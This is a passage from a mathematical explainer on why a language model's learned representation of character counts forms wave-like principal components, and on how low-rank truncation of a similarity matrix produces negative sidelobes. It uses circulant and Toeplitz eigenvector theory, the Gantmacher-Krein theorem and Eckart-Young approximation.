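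| Hue and date | OpenAI embedding model | not reported | yes |
| Year | GPT-2 small | not reported | yes |
| Orientation of a curved line | InceptionV1 | not reported | yes |

Outside Haiku, the only quantity here with both patterns is learned token position. The list also favours positive cases, since researchers are more likely to publish a striking curve than a shapeless cloud. Luo and Love's survey is less prone to this bias because they reported every model they compared, including the five of eight OPT and Galactica models that had largely lost the oscillation.

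## Why are the eigenvectors of a neighbour-only similarity matrix sine waves?

The second step of the low-rank argument, that the modes of the ideal similarity matrix are waves, follows mostly from one trigonometric identity:

cos((*j* − *d*)θ) + cos((*j* + *d*)θ) = 2 cos(*d*θ) cos(*j*θ)

Take a vector whose entry at position *j* is cos(*j*θ), a wave that advances by the angle θ at each step. Multiplying this vector by a similarity matrix replaces every entry with a weighted sum of the entries around it, and the similarities are the weights. If similarity depends only on distance, the entries *d* places to the left and *d* places to the right both have weight *f*(*d*). By the identity, they add up to a fixed multiple of the entry in the middle. The full sum is therefore cos(*j*θ) times

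*F*(θ) = *f*(0) + 2*f*(1) cos θ + 2*f*(2) cos 2θ + …

This factor is the same at every position, so the wave keeps its shape and changes only in height. It behaves like an eigenvector with eigenvalue *F*(θ), and the same holds for sines. The calculation fails only near the ends of a range, where some neighbours are missing.

### Values on a circle

A circle has no ends, so the result is exact there. Number the values from 0 to *n* − 1, with 0 following *n* − 1, and let *S* be the matrix that shifts a vector by one place, so that entry *j* of *Sx* is entry *j* + 1 of *x*. A circulant matrix *C* with first row *c*₀, *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on always gives weight *c*ₖ to the entry *k* places further round. *What Is a Circulant Matrix?* (2022) therefore writes it as a sum of shifts:

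*C* = *c*₀*I* + *c*₁*S* + *c*₂*S*² + … + *c*ₙ₋₁*S*ⁿ⁻¹

Here *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. Two shifts give the same result in either order, so each term commutes with *S*. Their sum *C* therefore also commutes with *S*, which means *CS* = *SC*.

If *y* is an eigenvector of *S* with eigenvalue ρ, then *Sy* = ρ*y*, so each entry of *y* is ρ times the one before it and *y* = (1, ρ, ρ², …) up to scale. The sequence returns to its start after *n* steps, so ρⁿ = 1. The solutions are the *n* complex numbers ρₘ = cos(2π*m*/*n*) + *i* sin(2π*m*/*n*), for *m* from 0 to *n* − 1. These eigenvalues are all different, so each has only one eigenvector, up to scale.

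If *y* is an eigenvector of *S* with eigenvalue ρ, then *S*(*Cy*) = *C*(*Sy*) = ρ(*Cy*), because the matrices commute. So *Cy* satisfies the same equation as *y* and must be a multiple of *y*, which makes *y* an eigenvector of *C* too. The *n* eigenvectors of *S* are mutually perpendicular, so they form a complete set of eigenvectors for *C*. In *Toeplitz and Circulant Matrices*, Gray reaches the same result by guessing that an eigenvector's entries are powers of some ρ and checking the guess.

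The first entry of *Cy* gives the eigenvalue, *c*₀ + *c*₁ρₘ + *c*₂ρₘ² + …, which is the discrete Fourier transform of the first row. In a similarity matrix, the weights *d* places to either side are equal, so the imaginary parts cancel. If the band reaches less than halfway round the circle, the sum is *F*(2π*m*/*n*), so the eigenvalues are the Fourier coefficients of the kernel.

The waves for *m* and *n* − *m* have the same eigenvalue, and combining them gives two real eigenvectors, a cosine and a sine with *m* cycles each. Strang (1999) notes in *The Discrete Cosine Transform* that the constant vector has no partner and, if *n* is even, neither does the vector that alternates between 1 and −1. The sine and cosine are the same wave a quarter of a cycle apart, and any mixture of them is also an eigenvector. All points on the circle are equivalent, so the matrix does not determine where the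 crests lie, and a program may return a pair with any phase.

Each pair of eigenvectors gives every value two coordinates, which place it on a circle in a plane. Moving to the next value rotates this point by 2π*m*/*n*. A single linear map that rotates each plane by its own angle therefore moves every vector to its successor. Gurnee and colleagues point out that highly curved codes do not generally have this property, but that the curve in Haiku does. One of Haiku's attention heads uses such a map to line up each count with a slightly larger line width. The code keeps this property when modes are removed, as long as each pair is kept or removed as a whole.

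The proof works for a band of any width, because all circulant matrices of the same size have the same eigenvectors and the kernel affects only the eigenvalues. In the model of natural images in *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* (Ricci, Merger and Goldt, 2026), the correlation between two pixels depends only on how far apart they are, so the same sines and cosines diagonalise the covariance matrix. Wave-like principal components are therefore evidence that similarity depends mainly on distance, but not that only neighbours are similar. The close match between Haiku's principal components and Fourier waves supports the low-rank argument in this limited sense.

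### Which bands can be similarity matrices?

A function of distance can be a kernel only if the similarity matrix it gives has no negative eigenvalues. Suppose vectors *v*₁ to *v*ₙ have similarity matrix *G*, and *x* is an eigenvector of *G* with length 1. The eigenvalue is the total of *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ*G*ᵢⱼ over all *i* and *j*. This total is also the squared length of the sum *x*₁*v*₁ + … + *x*ₙ*v*ₙ, so it cannot be negative.

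Conversely, if no eigenvalue is negative, the modes give coordinates for suitable vectors, as in the four-value example. So a kernel on a circle passes the test if *F*(2π*m*/*n*) is at least zero for every *m*.

Suppose that only immediate neighbours are similar, with cosine *b*. Then *F*(θ) = 1 + 2*b* cos θ. Its minimum is 1 − 2*b*, at the alternating wave, and it cannot be negative, so *b* can be at most 0.5. On a long range, neighbours must therefore be at least 60 degrees apart if each value is perpendicular to all non-neighbours. With only four values on a line, the cosine can reach about 0.62, because the fastest wave that fits is a little slower than the alternating wave.

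No set of vectors can produce a wide, flat band of similarity, however many dimensions they have. If each value's vector had a cosine of 1 with the vectors for the ten values on either side and 0 with the rest, the vectors for 1 and 11 would point in the same direction, and so would those for 11 and 21. The vectors for 1 and 21 would then also point in the same direction, but their cosine is supposed to be 0.

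Lowering the plateau helps only if it becomes very low. Suppose 150 values lie on a circle, and each has cosine *c* with the ten nearest values on each side. The wave with ten cycles sets the limit on *c*. Its crests are 15 places apart, so a window that extends ten places either side of a crest includes both neighbouring troughs. The eigenvalue for this wave is 1 − 5.57*c*, which can't be negative, so *c* can be at most about 0.18.

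A triangular band, in which similarity falls in a straight line from 1 to zero at distance *w*, does pass. To build it, give each value a vector with *w* consecutive non-zero coordinates, all equal to 1/√*w*, and start each vector one coordinate later than the last. Two values a distance *d* apart then have *w* − *d* of these coordinates in common, so their inner product is 1 − *d*/*w*. The coordinates can wrap around a circle if *w* is at most half its length. The eigenvalues there are

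*F*(θ) = (1/*w*) × (sin(*w*θ/2) / sin(θ/2))²

which is a square and so cannot be negative.

This means the first step of the argument also requires the similarity between neighbours to taper towards the edge of the band, unless that similarity is weak. Similarity matrices computed from a model's vectors always meet this condition, because vectors with those similarities exist.

A narrow triangular band has the same modes as a wide one, but it needs many more dimensions to account for the same share of the sum of the eigenvalues. With 150 values and *w* = 10, the constant and the two slowest pairs account for 32 per cent of the sum. With *w* = 50, the same five modes account for 90 per cent.

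Truncation keeps the largest modes, which are not always the slowest waves. For the triangular band with *w* = 10, the 25 largest modes are the constant and the twelve slowest pairs, but after those, the pair with 22 cycles comes before the pair with 13. This doesn't affect a six-dimensional code. If values ten apart were also similar, as in number features with a period of ten, some fast waves would be among the largest modes.

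### Values on a line

A character count has a lowest and a highest value, so the rows at the ends of its matrix have fewer neighbours. The effect is easiest to work out for a matrix with *a* on the diagonal, *b* directly beside it and zeros elsewhere. Number the values from 1 to *n*. For a vector *x* with eigenvalue λ, each row away from the ends requires

*bx*ⱼ₋₁ + *ax*ⱼ + *bx*ⱼ₊₁ = λ*x*ⱼ

The wave *x*ⱼ = sin(*j*θ) satisfies this for any θ, with λ = *a* + 2*b* cos θ. The first row has no term for *x*₀, but this makes no difference, because the wave is zero there. The last row has no term for *x*ₙ₊₁, so the wave must be zero at *n* + 1 as well. That restricts θ to whole multiples of π/(*n* + 1), and the modes are

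*x*ⱼ = sin(π*jk*/(*n* + 1)), with λₖ = *a* + 2*b* cos(π*k*/(*n* + 1)), for *k* = 1, …, *n*

All *n* eigenvalues are different, so there are no other modes. Noschese (2023) gives the same formula for the eigenvalues. For the four-value matrix in the introduction, with *n* = 4, *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5, the angles are 36, 72, 108 and 144 degrees, and the eigenvalues are 1.81, 1.31, 0.69 and 0.19. The *k* = 1 mode has entries 0.59, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.59, which become 0.37, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.37 after scaling to length 1.

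Cosines arise from a different treatment of the ends. The standard example is the Laplacian of a path graph, which is *n* points in a row with neighbours linked. This matrix has −1 for each pair of linked points, and each diagonal entry is the number of links at that point, which is 2 in the interior and 1 at the ends. The inner product of a vector *x* with the Laplacian times *x* is the sum of the squared differences between neighbouring entries, so it measures how rough *x* is.

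Number the points from 0 to *n* − 1 and try *x*ⱼ = cos((*j* + ½)θ). In the interior rows, this wave has eigenvalue 2 − 2 cos θ. The first row contains *x*₀ − *x*₁ instead of −*x*₋₁ + 2*x*₀ − *x*₁, and the two are equal if *x*₋₁ = *x*₀. The half-step in the formula ensures this, since cos(−θ/2) = cos(θ/2). At the other end, the wave must satisfy *x*ₙ = *x*ₙ₋₁, which requires sin(*n*θ) = 0. The modes are therefore

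*x*ⱼ = cos(π*k*(*j* + ½)/*n*), with λₖ = 4 sin²(π*k*/2*n*), for *k* = 0, …, *n* − 1

Because the Laplacian measures roughness, its slowest waves have the smallest eigenvalues. Subtracting half of it from twice the identity gives a similarity matrix with the same modes in the opposite order. This matrix has 1 on the diagonal and 0.5 beside it, like the four-value matrix, except that the first and last diagonal entries are 1.5. Changing a few corner entries is thus enough to switch between the types of wave:

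| | Line, unchanged | Line, mirrored ends | Circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Change to the four-value matrix** | none | 1.5 at both ends of the diagonal | 0.5 in the other two corners |
| **Eigenvalues** | 1.81, 1.31, 0.69, 0.19 | 2, 1.71, 1, 0.29 | 2, 1, 1, 0 |
| **Slowest mode** | 0.37, 0.60, 0.60, 0.37 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 |
| **Next mode** | 0.60, 0.37, −0.37, −0.60 | 0.65, 0.27, −0.27, −0.65 | 0.71, 0, −0.71, 0 |

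In the unchanged matrix, the missing neighbour acts like an entry of zero, which produces sines. In the mirrored one, it acts like a copy of the end entry, so the wave is flat at the ends and forms a cosine. Yueh, in *Eigenvalues of Several Tridiagonal Matrices*, reports that altering the two corner entries moves the angles in the eigenvalues from multiples of π/(*n* + 1) to multiples of π/*n*. Strang considers other combinations, with zero value or zero slope at either end, applied either at a point or halfway between two points. These give eight families of cosines and eight of sines.

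The cosine and sine eigenvectors are both parts of waves on a larger circle. For the cosines, the *n* values and their mirror image form a circle of 2*n* positions, and the cosines are the waves on it that look the same in both directions. The sines come from a circle of 2(*n* + 1) positions, where the mirrored half has the opposite sign and the two turning points are zero. Waves on a circle must complete whole cycles, so modes on a line, which follow only half of the larger circle, advance by half-cycles.

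A cosine similarity matrix has 1 all along the diagonal, so a band one step wide has eigenvectors that are exact sine waves. In a matrix of inner products, the first and last diagonal entries are larger than the rest if the vectors at the ends are longer than the others. When these end entries are well above 1.5, some eigenvectors stop being waves. If they are 2, the leading eigenvectors on a long line are largest at the ends and shrink by about half with each step inwards.

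The ends also determine what centring does. On a circle or a mirrored line, the constant vector is itself a mode, so centring removes only that mode. On an unchanged line, the slowest mode is an arch rather than a constant, so centring mixes the modes that are symmetric about the middle but not the antisymmetric ones. The leading principal component of the four-value example is therefore still exactly the second sine wave.

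### Wider bands on a line

If similarity extends several places to each side, several rows at each end of the matrix are incomplete, and a single wave usually cannot satisfy the eigenvector equation in all of them. However, cosines remain exact eigenvectors for a band of any shape if the matrix reflects the similarities that would fall beyond each end back into the range. The matrix is then no longer Toeplitz, but it differs from a Toeplitz matrix only near the ends.

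Without this folding, an eigenvector is a combination of simpler sequences that satisfy the interior rows. For the leading modes of a triangular band, these sequences are one wave and several terms that shrink with distance from the ends. For example, five values can have similarities of 1, 2/3 and 1/3 at distances of 0, 1 and 2, and zero beyond that. Scaled so that its middle entry is 1, the slowest mode is then (0.59, 0.87, 1, 0.87, 0.59). The corresponding sine wave is (0.50, 0.87, 1, 0.87, 0.50), so the two differ almost entirely in their end entries.

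Some properties still hold exactly for a Toeplitz similarity matrix of any size. Reversing the order of the values leaves the matrix unchanged, so it commutes with the reversal, just as a circulant matrix commutes with the shift. Any mode whose eigenvalue no other mode shares must then be either symmetric or antisymmetric about the middle. Gray also proves that every eigenvalue lies between the minimum and maximum of *F*(θ), by expressing each eigenvalue as a weighted average of *F* over all angles. A kernel whose *F*(θ) is never negative therefore gives a valid similarity matrix on a line of any length. If *F* is negative for some range of angles, the matrix may still be valid on a short line, but it becomes invalid once the line is long enough.

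For large *n*, a banded Toeplitz matrix is almost circulant. Gray makes it exactly circulant by filling in the two empty corners, as if the last value were next to the first. For 150 values and a triangular band with *w* = 10, this changes 90 of the 22,500 entries, and the new entries contribute about 1.6 per cent of the sum of squared entries in the completed matrix. The number of new entries depends only on the width of the band, so their share shrinks as *n* grows.

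Gray uses this approximation to prove a special case of Szegő's theorem. As *n* grows with the kernel fixed, the average of *H*(λ) over all the eigenvalues approaches the average of *H*(*F*(θ)) over all angles, for any continuous function *H*. The eigenvalues as a group are therefore distributed like evenly spaced samples of *F*, so we can estimate how many large modes a band has without computing them. In the example with 150 values, *F* is above half its maximum for about 9 per cent of angles, so about 13 modes should have eigenvalues above half the maximum.

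Szegő's theorem doesn't describe individual eigenvalues or the shapes of eigenvectors, and it applies in the limit where the band is very narrow compared with the range. A count up to 150 with a band ten wide is some way from this limit, and a broad similarity curve that spans much of the range is not close to it at all. The evidence that eigenvectors of finite matrices are nearly waves must therefore come from the interior rows, or from computing the eigenvectors. According to Strang, the inventors of the discrete cosine transform proposed it in 1974 because its waves are close to the eigenvectors of a matrix in which similarity falls exponentially with distance.

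### Waves without a constant kernel

In a trained model, the similarity curve can vary from place to place, as the dilation in Haiku shows. A theorem by Felix Gantmacher and Mark Krein explains why the modes can still oscillate in an orderly way. According to *Spectral Properties of Totally Positive Kernels and Matrices* (2021), Gantmacher and Krein announced their results in 1935 and set out nearly all of the matrix theory in a 1937 paper.

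Their conditions involve the minors of a matrix. A minor is the determinant of the entries where some chosen rows cross an equal number of chosen columns. A matrix is totally nonnegative if none of its minors is negative. For single entries, this means that no similarity is negative. For two rows and two columns, it means that matching the rows and columns in order gives at least as large a product of similarities as matching them crosswise. Larger minors add conditions that are harder to picture.

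The theorem applies to matrices that Gantmacher and Krein called oscillatory. *Spectral theory for Markov chains* (2026) gives their criterion, which is that a totally nonnegative matrix is oscillatory if and only if it has no zero eigenvalue and all the entries directly beside the diagonal are positive. The eigenvalues of an oscillatory matrix are positive and distinct. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue has entries of one sign, and the one with the *j*-th largest eigenvalue changes sign exactly *j* − 1 times.

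None of this requires similarity to depend only on distance. Take the four-value matrix again, but let the three neighbouring pairs have cosines of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, so that similarity increases along the range. The matrix meets the conditions, and its modes are:

| Eigenvalue | at 1 | at 2 | at 3 | at 4 | Sign changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.67 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1.22 | 0.67 | 0.50 | −0.22 | −0.50 | 1 |
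| 0.78 | 0.67 | −0.50 | −0.22 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 0.33 | 0.22 | −0.50 | 0.67 | −0.50 | 3 |

The slowest mode now peaks at 3 instead of midway between 2 and 3, and the others are also lopsided. The theorem determines how many times each mode crosses zero, but not where it crosses or how high its peaks are. It still shows that the slowest modes have the largest eigenvalues, which is all the low-rank argument requires from this step.

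However, many plausible bands do not meet the full conditions, and the exact shape of the taper can decide whether the full theorem applies. The triangular band with similarities of 1, 2/3 and 1/3 fails because the minor from rows 1 to 3 and columns 2 to 4 is about −0.07. The band with similarities of 1, 2/3 and 1/6 meets the conditions. Its values are the binomial coefficients 6, 4 and 1 divided by 6, which come from repeatedly adding neighbouring entries, and this process cannot create a negative minor.

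*Gantmakher-Krein theorem for 2-totally nonnegative operators in ideal spaces* (2008) quotes a partial version of the theorem that covers more cases. In this version, conditions on minors with up to *k* rows determine the sign changes of only the first *k* modes. A triangular band on a line meets the conditions for *k* = 2, so its slowest mode must have one sign and its second must change sign once. The theorem doesn't determine how many times the third mode changes sign, but in the five-value example it does so twice.

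The theorem doesn't apply to a circle either, because the sine and cosine in each pair share an eigenvalue and an oscillatory matrix has no repeated eigenvalues. It also doesn't apply directly to the matrices researchers have measured in Haiku, because those contain negative similarities. It applies to the ideal matrix before truncation. Truncation leaves the remaining modes unchanged, so they keep the same number of sign changes even when the truncated matrix no longer meets the theorem's conditions.

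## Why does cutting the matrix to low rank produce sidelobes?

Each mode of a neighbour-only similarity matrix is a wave that extends over the whole range. The similarities outside the band are zero only because the waves cancel there. Truncation removes the fast waves, so the slow ones no longer cancel completely, and the remainder forms the sidelobes. Wherever the original similarity was zero, the truncated similarity is minus the sum of the dropped modes' contributions.

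### From an ideal matrix to vectors in a few dimensions

In an appendix to their Haiku study, Gurnee and colleagues work through the truncation for values on a circle. They start with *n* vectors of length 1, each similar to its neighbours and perpendicular to all the others. The similarity matrix *X* of these vectors is circulant, and each row has one narrow peak. Let *u*₁, *u*₂ and so on be its modes, scaled to length 1, with eigenvalues σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σₙ. The matrix is then a sum with one term for each mode:

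*X* = σ₁*u*₁*u*₁ᵀ + σ₂*u*₂*u*₂ᵀ + … + σₙ*u*ₙ*u*ₙᵀ

Here *uu*ᵀ is the matrix whose entry (*i*, *j*) is the product of entries *i* and *j* of *u*. Keeping only the first *k* terms gives the truncated matrix *X*ₖ.

We recover vectors from *X*ₖ by taking its square root, replacing each σ in the sum with √σ. Multiplying this root by itself gives *X*ₖ because the modes are perpendicular and have length 1. The root is symmetric, so the inner product of its columns *i* and *j* is entry (*i*, *j*) of *X*ₖ. Column *j* can therefore serve as the new vector for value *j*. It still has *n* entries, but all the columns lie in a *k*-dimensional space. The square root of the full matrix *X* gives the ideal vectors in the same way, and projecting those onto the *k* kept modes gives the same low-dimensional vectors.

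The reason for keeping the largest modes is a theorem from psychometrics. Eckart and Young (1936), in *The Approximation of One Matrix by Another of Lower Rank*, were interested in factor theory, which explains many measurements by a few underlying factors. They looked for the lower-rank matrix with the smallest total squared error and found that a solution always exists and is usually unique. It is the truncation described above. *Randomized Algorithms for Low-Rank Matrix and Tensor Decompositions* (2025) gives the error in two forms, which for a similarity matrix become:

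- sum of squared errors over all entries = σₖ₊₁² + σₖ₊₂² + … + σₙ²
- largest factor by which the error matrix stretches any vector = σₖ₊₁

The second form has a short proof. Any matrix *B* of rank *k* maps everything into *k* dimensions, so it must send some non-zero combination of the *k* + 1 leading modes of the ideal matrix *X* to zero. *X* stretches that combination by a factor of at least σₖ₊₁, and so does the error *X* − *B*, because *B* sends the combination to zero. Truncation leaves an error of exactly σₖ₊₁, so no other rank-*k* matrix can do better.

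A low-rank matrix is useful here only if its entries are the similarities between some set of vectors, which rules out negative eigenvalues. *Rank Is Not Capacity* (2026) proves that the truncated matrix is still the best approximation under this condition. It is the best among all matrices of that rank, and it meets the condition because the kept eigenvalues are all positive.

A network could also reach the truncated code without computing eigenvectors. If it adjusts *k*-dimensional vectors to minimize the squared error between their inner products and the ideal ones, the best solution is again the projection onto the *k* leading modes. *A Neural Network with Local Learning Rules for Minor Subspace Analysis* (2021) describes this approach, called similarity matching, and how simple networks can carry it out one input at a time. Language models, however, are trained to predict text rather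 than to match a table of similarities.

### Five modes by hand

Gurnee and colleagues illustrate the construction with rank 5. For a narrow band on a circle, the five largest modes are the constant and the two slowest pairs of waves. Let λₘ be the eigenvalue of the waves with *m* cycles. Value *j* then has the coordinates

√(λ₀/*n*), √(2λ₁/*n*) cos φ, √(2λ₁/*n*) sin φ, √(2λ₂/*n*) cos 2φ, √(2λ₂/*n*) sin 2φ

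where φ = 2π*j*/*n* is the angle of the value on the circle. In the inner product of two such vectors, each pair combines through the identity cos *a* cos *b* + sin *a* sin *b* = cos(*a* − *b*). The similarity therefore depends only on the angle θ between the two values:

*g*(θ) = (λ₀ + 2λ₁ cos θ + 2λ₂ cos 2θ)/*n*

For an extremely narrow peak, the three eigenvalues are almost equal. Setting them equal and dividing by the value at θ = 0 gives (1 + 2 cos θ + 2 cos 2θ)/5. The table shows how the three terms add up and gives the distance in steps for 150 values.

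| Angle θ | Steps | Constant | 2 cos θ | 2 cos 2θ | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 36° | 15 | 1 | 1.62 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| 72° | 30 | 1 | 0.62 | −1.62 | 0 |
| 104.5° | 43.5 | 1 | −0.50 | −1.75 | −0.25 |
| 144° | 60 | 1 | −1.62 | 0.62 | 0 |
| 180° | 75 | 1 | −2 | 2 | 0.20 |

Near 104.5°, both waves are negative and together outweigh the constant, so the similarity is negative. At 180°, the slow wave is at its lowest point, but the fast wave is back at its peak, so the similarity is positive again.

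At the trough, the slope of the curve is zero. The derivative of 1 + 2 cos θ + 2 cos 2θ is −2 sin θ (1 + 4 cos θ), which is zero between the two ends only where cos θ = −1/4. The sum there is 1 − 0.5 − 1.75 = −1.25, a quarter of the peak value of 5 with the opposite sign.

With unequal eigenvalues, the same calculation puts the trough where cos θ = −λ₁/(4λ₂). This equation has a solution below 180° only if λ₂ is more than a quarter of λ₁. Otherwise, the similarity keeps falling all the way to the opposite side of the circle.

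### Narrow and wide bands

The appendix describes the ideal kernel only as a function with a narrow peak. The triangular band from the previous section is a concrete example, with similarity falling linearly from 1 to zero at distance *w*. With 150 values and *w* = 10, the eigenvalues include λ₀ = 10, λ₁ = 9.86 and λ₂ = 9.43. These three are nearly equal, so the result should resemble the table above.

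The five kept modes account for 32 per cent of the sum of the eigenvalues, which equals the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries. All the vectors on the circle still have the same length, so each diagonal entry falls from 1 to 0.32. Dividing the inner products by 0.32 gives the cosines, which fall to −0.24 at 44 steps and rise to 0.19 at 75 steps.

With *w* = 40, the eigenvalues are 40, 31.5 and 14.1, and the same five modes keep 87 per cent of the trace. The trough reaches only −0.04. The next table compares four widths at rank 5. Its third column gives the largest dropped eigenvalue as a percentage of the largest kept one.

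| Half-width *w* | Trace kept | Largest dropped eigenvalue | Similarity first reaches zero | Trough | At 75 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% | 88% | 30 steps | −0.24 at 44 steps | 0.19 |
| 20 | 59% | 57% | 32 steps | −0.19 at 45 steps | 0.15 |
| 30 | 78% | 25% | 36 steps | −0.12 at 47 steps | 0.10 |
| 40 | 87% | 5% | 43 steps | −0.04 at 52 steps | 0.04 |

Ringing is strong when the cut removes modes whose eigenvalues are still large. For a triangular band, the eigenvalues decline as the waves get faster and first reach zero at about *n*/*w* cycles. A rank-5 code keeps only waves of up to two cycles. With *w* = 10, the eigenvalues reach zero at 15 cycles, so they have barely begun to decline at the cut. With *w* = 50, they reach zero at three cycles, the first frequency the code drops. The trough then reaches only about −0.01, and almost no rebound follows.

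The number of values affects the curve only through the ratio *n*/*w*. A count up to 1,500 with a band of half-width 100 would give almost the same curve as a count up to 150 with a half-width of 10.

Keeping more modes has the same effect on the sidelobes as widening the band. For *w* = 10:

| Modes kept | Trace kept | Largest dropped eigenvalue | Trough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32% | 88% | −0.24 at 44 steps |
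| 13 | 71% | 46% | −0.14 at 18 steps |
| 25 | 90% | 5% | −0.01 at 13 steps |

The trace also sets an upper limit on the sidelobes. Outside the original band, the truncated similarity is the sum of the missing modes with the sign reversed. Each mode contributes at most its amplitude, so a sidelobe's size relative to the peak cannot exceed the dropped part of the trace divided by the kept part. For *w* = 40, this limit is 0.14, about three times the actual depth. For *w* = 10 at rank 5, it is greater than 1, so it does not constrain a cosine.

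These calculations may explain why Haiku's ringing becomes stronger over the first few layers while the central peak narrows. Keeping the same number of modes but giving more weight to the faster ones produces both changes, as in the step from *w* = 40 to *w* = 10. Adding modes to a code for a fixed ideal band would also narrow the peak, but it would weaken the rebounds. The eigenvalues of each layer's similarity matrix would show whether the change in weights is the right explanation.

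### Why the central peak widens

The ideal band with *w* = 10 reaches zero after 10 steps, but its rank-5 version takes 30. No choice of weights could make the rank-5 curve as narrow as the original. The fastest wave in the code completes two cycles around the circle, so it takes an eighth of the circle, about 19 steps, to fall from its crest to zero. The other terms are also positive up to that point. Since the weights in a similarity matrix cannot be negative, the sum of the terms cannot reach zero sooner.

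The wide peak also makes negative similarities unavoidable in this example. Each row of the ideal matrix adds up to 10. This total comes entirely from the constant mode, because every other mode adds up to zero around the circle. Truncation keeps the constant mode, so each row of the truncated matrix also adds up to 10. But the widened central peak alone adds up to about 11.7, so the rest of the row must add up to about −1.7.

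Gurnee and colleagues describe the same effect in terms of superposition, in which features share dimensions. When the count features share dimensions, the diagonal stripe in their similarity matrix widens and ringing stripes appear beside it.

### Half a pair

Rank 5 suits a circle because it includes exactly the constant and two complete sine-cosine pairs. A sixth mode has to come from the three-cycle pair, whose sine and cosine have the same eigenvalue, so either one, or any mixture of the two, fits equally well. *Matrix Recipes for Hard Thresholding Methods* (2012) notes that the best low-rank matrix is not always unique when singular values (for a similarity matrix, its eigenvalues) are equal, and breaks such ties with a fixed ordering.

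Whichever wave the code keeps, the values on the circle stop being equivalent. Suppose it keeps the cosine. The sixth coordinate then adds

(2λ₃/*n*) cos 3φ cos 3φ′ = (λ₃/*n*) (cos 3(φ − φ′) + cos 3(φ + φ′))

to the similarity of values at angles φ and φ′. The second term depends on where the two values lie and not just on the distance between them, so the matrix is no longer Toeplitz. The lengths of the vectors vary as well. With *w* = 10, a vector at one of the wave's crests or troughs is about 17 per cent longer than a vector at one of its zeros.

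None of this makes Haiku's six dimensions anomalous. The modes of a line do not normally come in pairs with equal eigenvalues, so keeping an even number of them does not split a pair. Even on a circle, six principal components would form three complete pairs, because centring removes the constant mode.

### Why squared error allows negative similarities

The squared-error criterion weights every entry of the matrix equally and has no extra penalty for negative values, so a similarity of −0.1 in place of zero adds the same error as +0.1. For *w* = 10, the rank-5 matrix has 0.32 on the diagonal instead of 1, and −0.08 at the bottom of the trough instead of 0 (before rescaling to cosines). The squared error of the diagonal entry is almost 80 times that of the trough entry. The best low-rank approximation can therefore include a shallow trough if this preserves more of the peak.

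A rank-5 matrix can keep every similarity positive if it gives the faster waves small enough weights, but it then fits the ideal matrix less well in squared error. According to *Singular Value Decomposition* (2026), truncation is the right method only for finding the matrix of a given rank that is closest in Euclidean distance. An application that requires non-negative entries needs another method, such as non-negative matrix factorisation.

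Some simple neural networks perform the same kind of similarity matching as before, but with the requirement that no output be negative, much as a biological neuron's firing rate cannot fall below zero. *Neuroscience-inspired online unsupervised learning algorithms* (2019) gives the solution for points on a circle. Each output responds to one stretch of the circle, with a response shaped like the top of a cosine wave, and is zero elsewhere. The stretches overlap and together cover the circle. Vectors with no negative entries cannot have a negative inner product, so these codes have no troughs below zero.

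A code without negative similarities needs more dimensions. *Flexible Online Representation Learning Based on Similarity Matching* (2026) used input points on rings and similar closed shapes in a plane, so their similarity matrices had rank 2. The similarity matrices of the learned outputs were non-negative, as the constraint requires, but had high rank. Haiku has both kinds of code. The activities of its ten count features are local hills that never go below zero, while the directions those features add to the residual stream have negative cosines. Coordinates in the residual stream can have either sign, so nothing built into a transformer prevents negative similarities there.

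The theorem does not cover the rescaling that transformers apply to their vectors. The best rank-5 vectors for *w* = 10 have length 0.57, while the ideal ones have length 1. Stretching them afterwards leaves the cosines unchanged, but the stretched vectors are no longer the best fit. If every vector must have length 1 from the start, and the code must still treat all values on the circle alike, minimising the squared error adds the same amount to each kept eigenvalue, which brings their ratios closer to 1. For *w* = 10, the eigenvalues become 30.3, 30.1 and 29.7. Fixing the lengths therefore makes the ringing slightly stronger, deepening the trough from −0.24 to −0.25 for *w* = 10 and from −0.04 to −0.06 for *w* = 40.

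### The ideal matrix is an assumption

Researchers can compute the similarity matrix of a model's actual vectors but cannot observe the matrix those vectors supposedly approximate. Gurnee and colleagues choose the ideal band because it would be a sensible code in 150 dimensions, and no measurement of Haiku shows that training pushes the model toward such a band. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) starts instead from a kernel that researchers can estimate by counting how often words occur together.

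The low-rank matrix doesn't determine the ideal one, either. A rank-5 code on a circle determines λ₀, λ₁ and λ₂ but not the other eigenvalues. Any ideal matrix with the same three values and smaller ones after them produces the same code. The ideal matrix could be the triangular band with *w* = 10, or it could be the rank-5 matrix itself, in which case the cut removed nothing and the ringing was part of the model's target.

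The 95 per cent figure for Haiku's six components cannot settle this, because it is a share of the variance in the model's actual code, while the calculations above depend on the share of the ideal matrix that survived. A code whose five dimensions hold all of its own variance could preserve 32 per cent or 87 per cent of the ideal matrix. The probes' typical error of five characters does not give the width of the ideal band either, because it measures how well the compressed code separates counts, and compression widens the peak.

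A specific assumption about the ideal kernel is easier to test. If the kernel is a triangular band, *w* alone determines the ratios of all the eigenvalues. For 150 values on a circle, if the second pair of waves has an eigenvalue 45 per cent as large as the first pair's, *w* must be about 40, and the third pair's eigenvalue should be about 7 per cent of the first's. A very different third eigenvalue would be evidence against a triangular band, but another tapered band might still fit.

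Comparing models of different sizes could provide a test that depends less on the exact shape. If limited room keeps a model from reaching a narrow ideal band, then models trained on the same text with wider residual streams should devote more dimensions to the count, which should make their central peaks narrower and their sidelobes shallower. If the ringing code is itself the target, extra room should make little difference.

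## Is this the Gibbs phenomenon, and can the sidelobes be suppressed?

Gurnee and colleagues give the Gibbs phenomenon as an example of the ringing they mean. Both come from adding up slow waves and leaving out fast ones. But the Gibbs phenomenon in the strict sense needs a sudden jump, which the similarity curve of a useful code for a count cannot contain. Gibbs ringing also persists however many waves the sum includes, whereas the sidelobes of a similarity matrix fade as more waves are included. Engineers reduce ringing by weakening fast waves gradually instead of cutting them off, and a low-rank code could do the same.

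### The overshoot of a square wave

Take a wave that equals −1 for angles between −180° and 0° and 1 for angles between 0° and 180°. Its Fourier series is

(4/π) × (sin θ + (1/3) sin 3θ + (1/5) sin 5θ + …)

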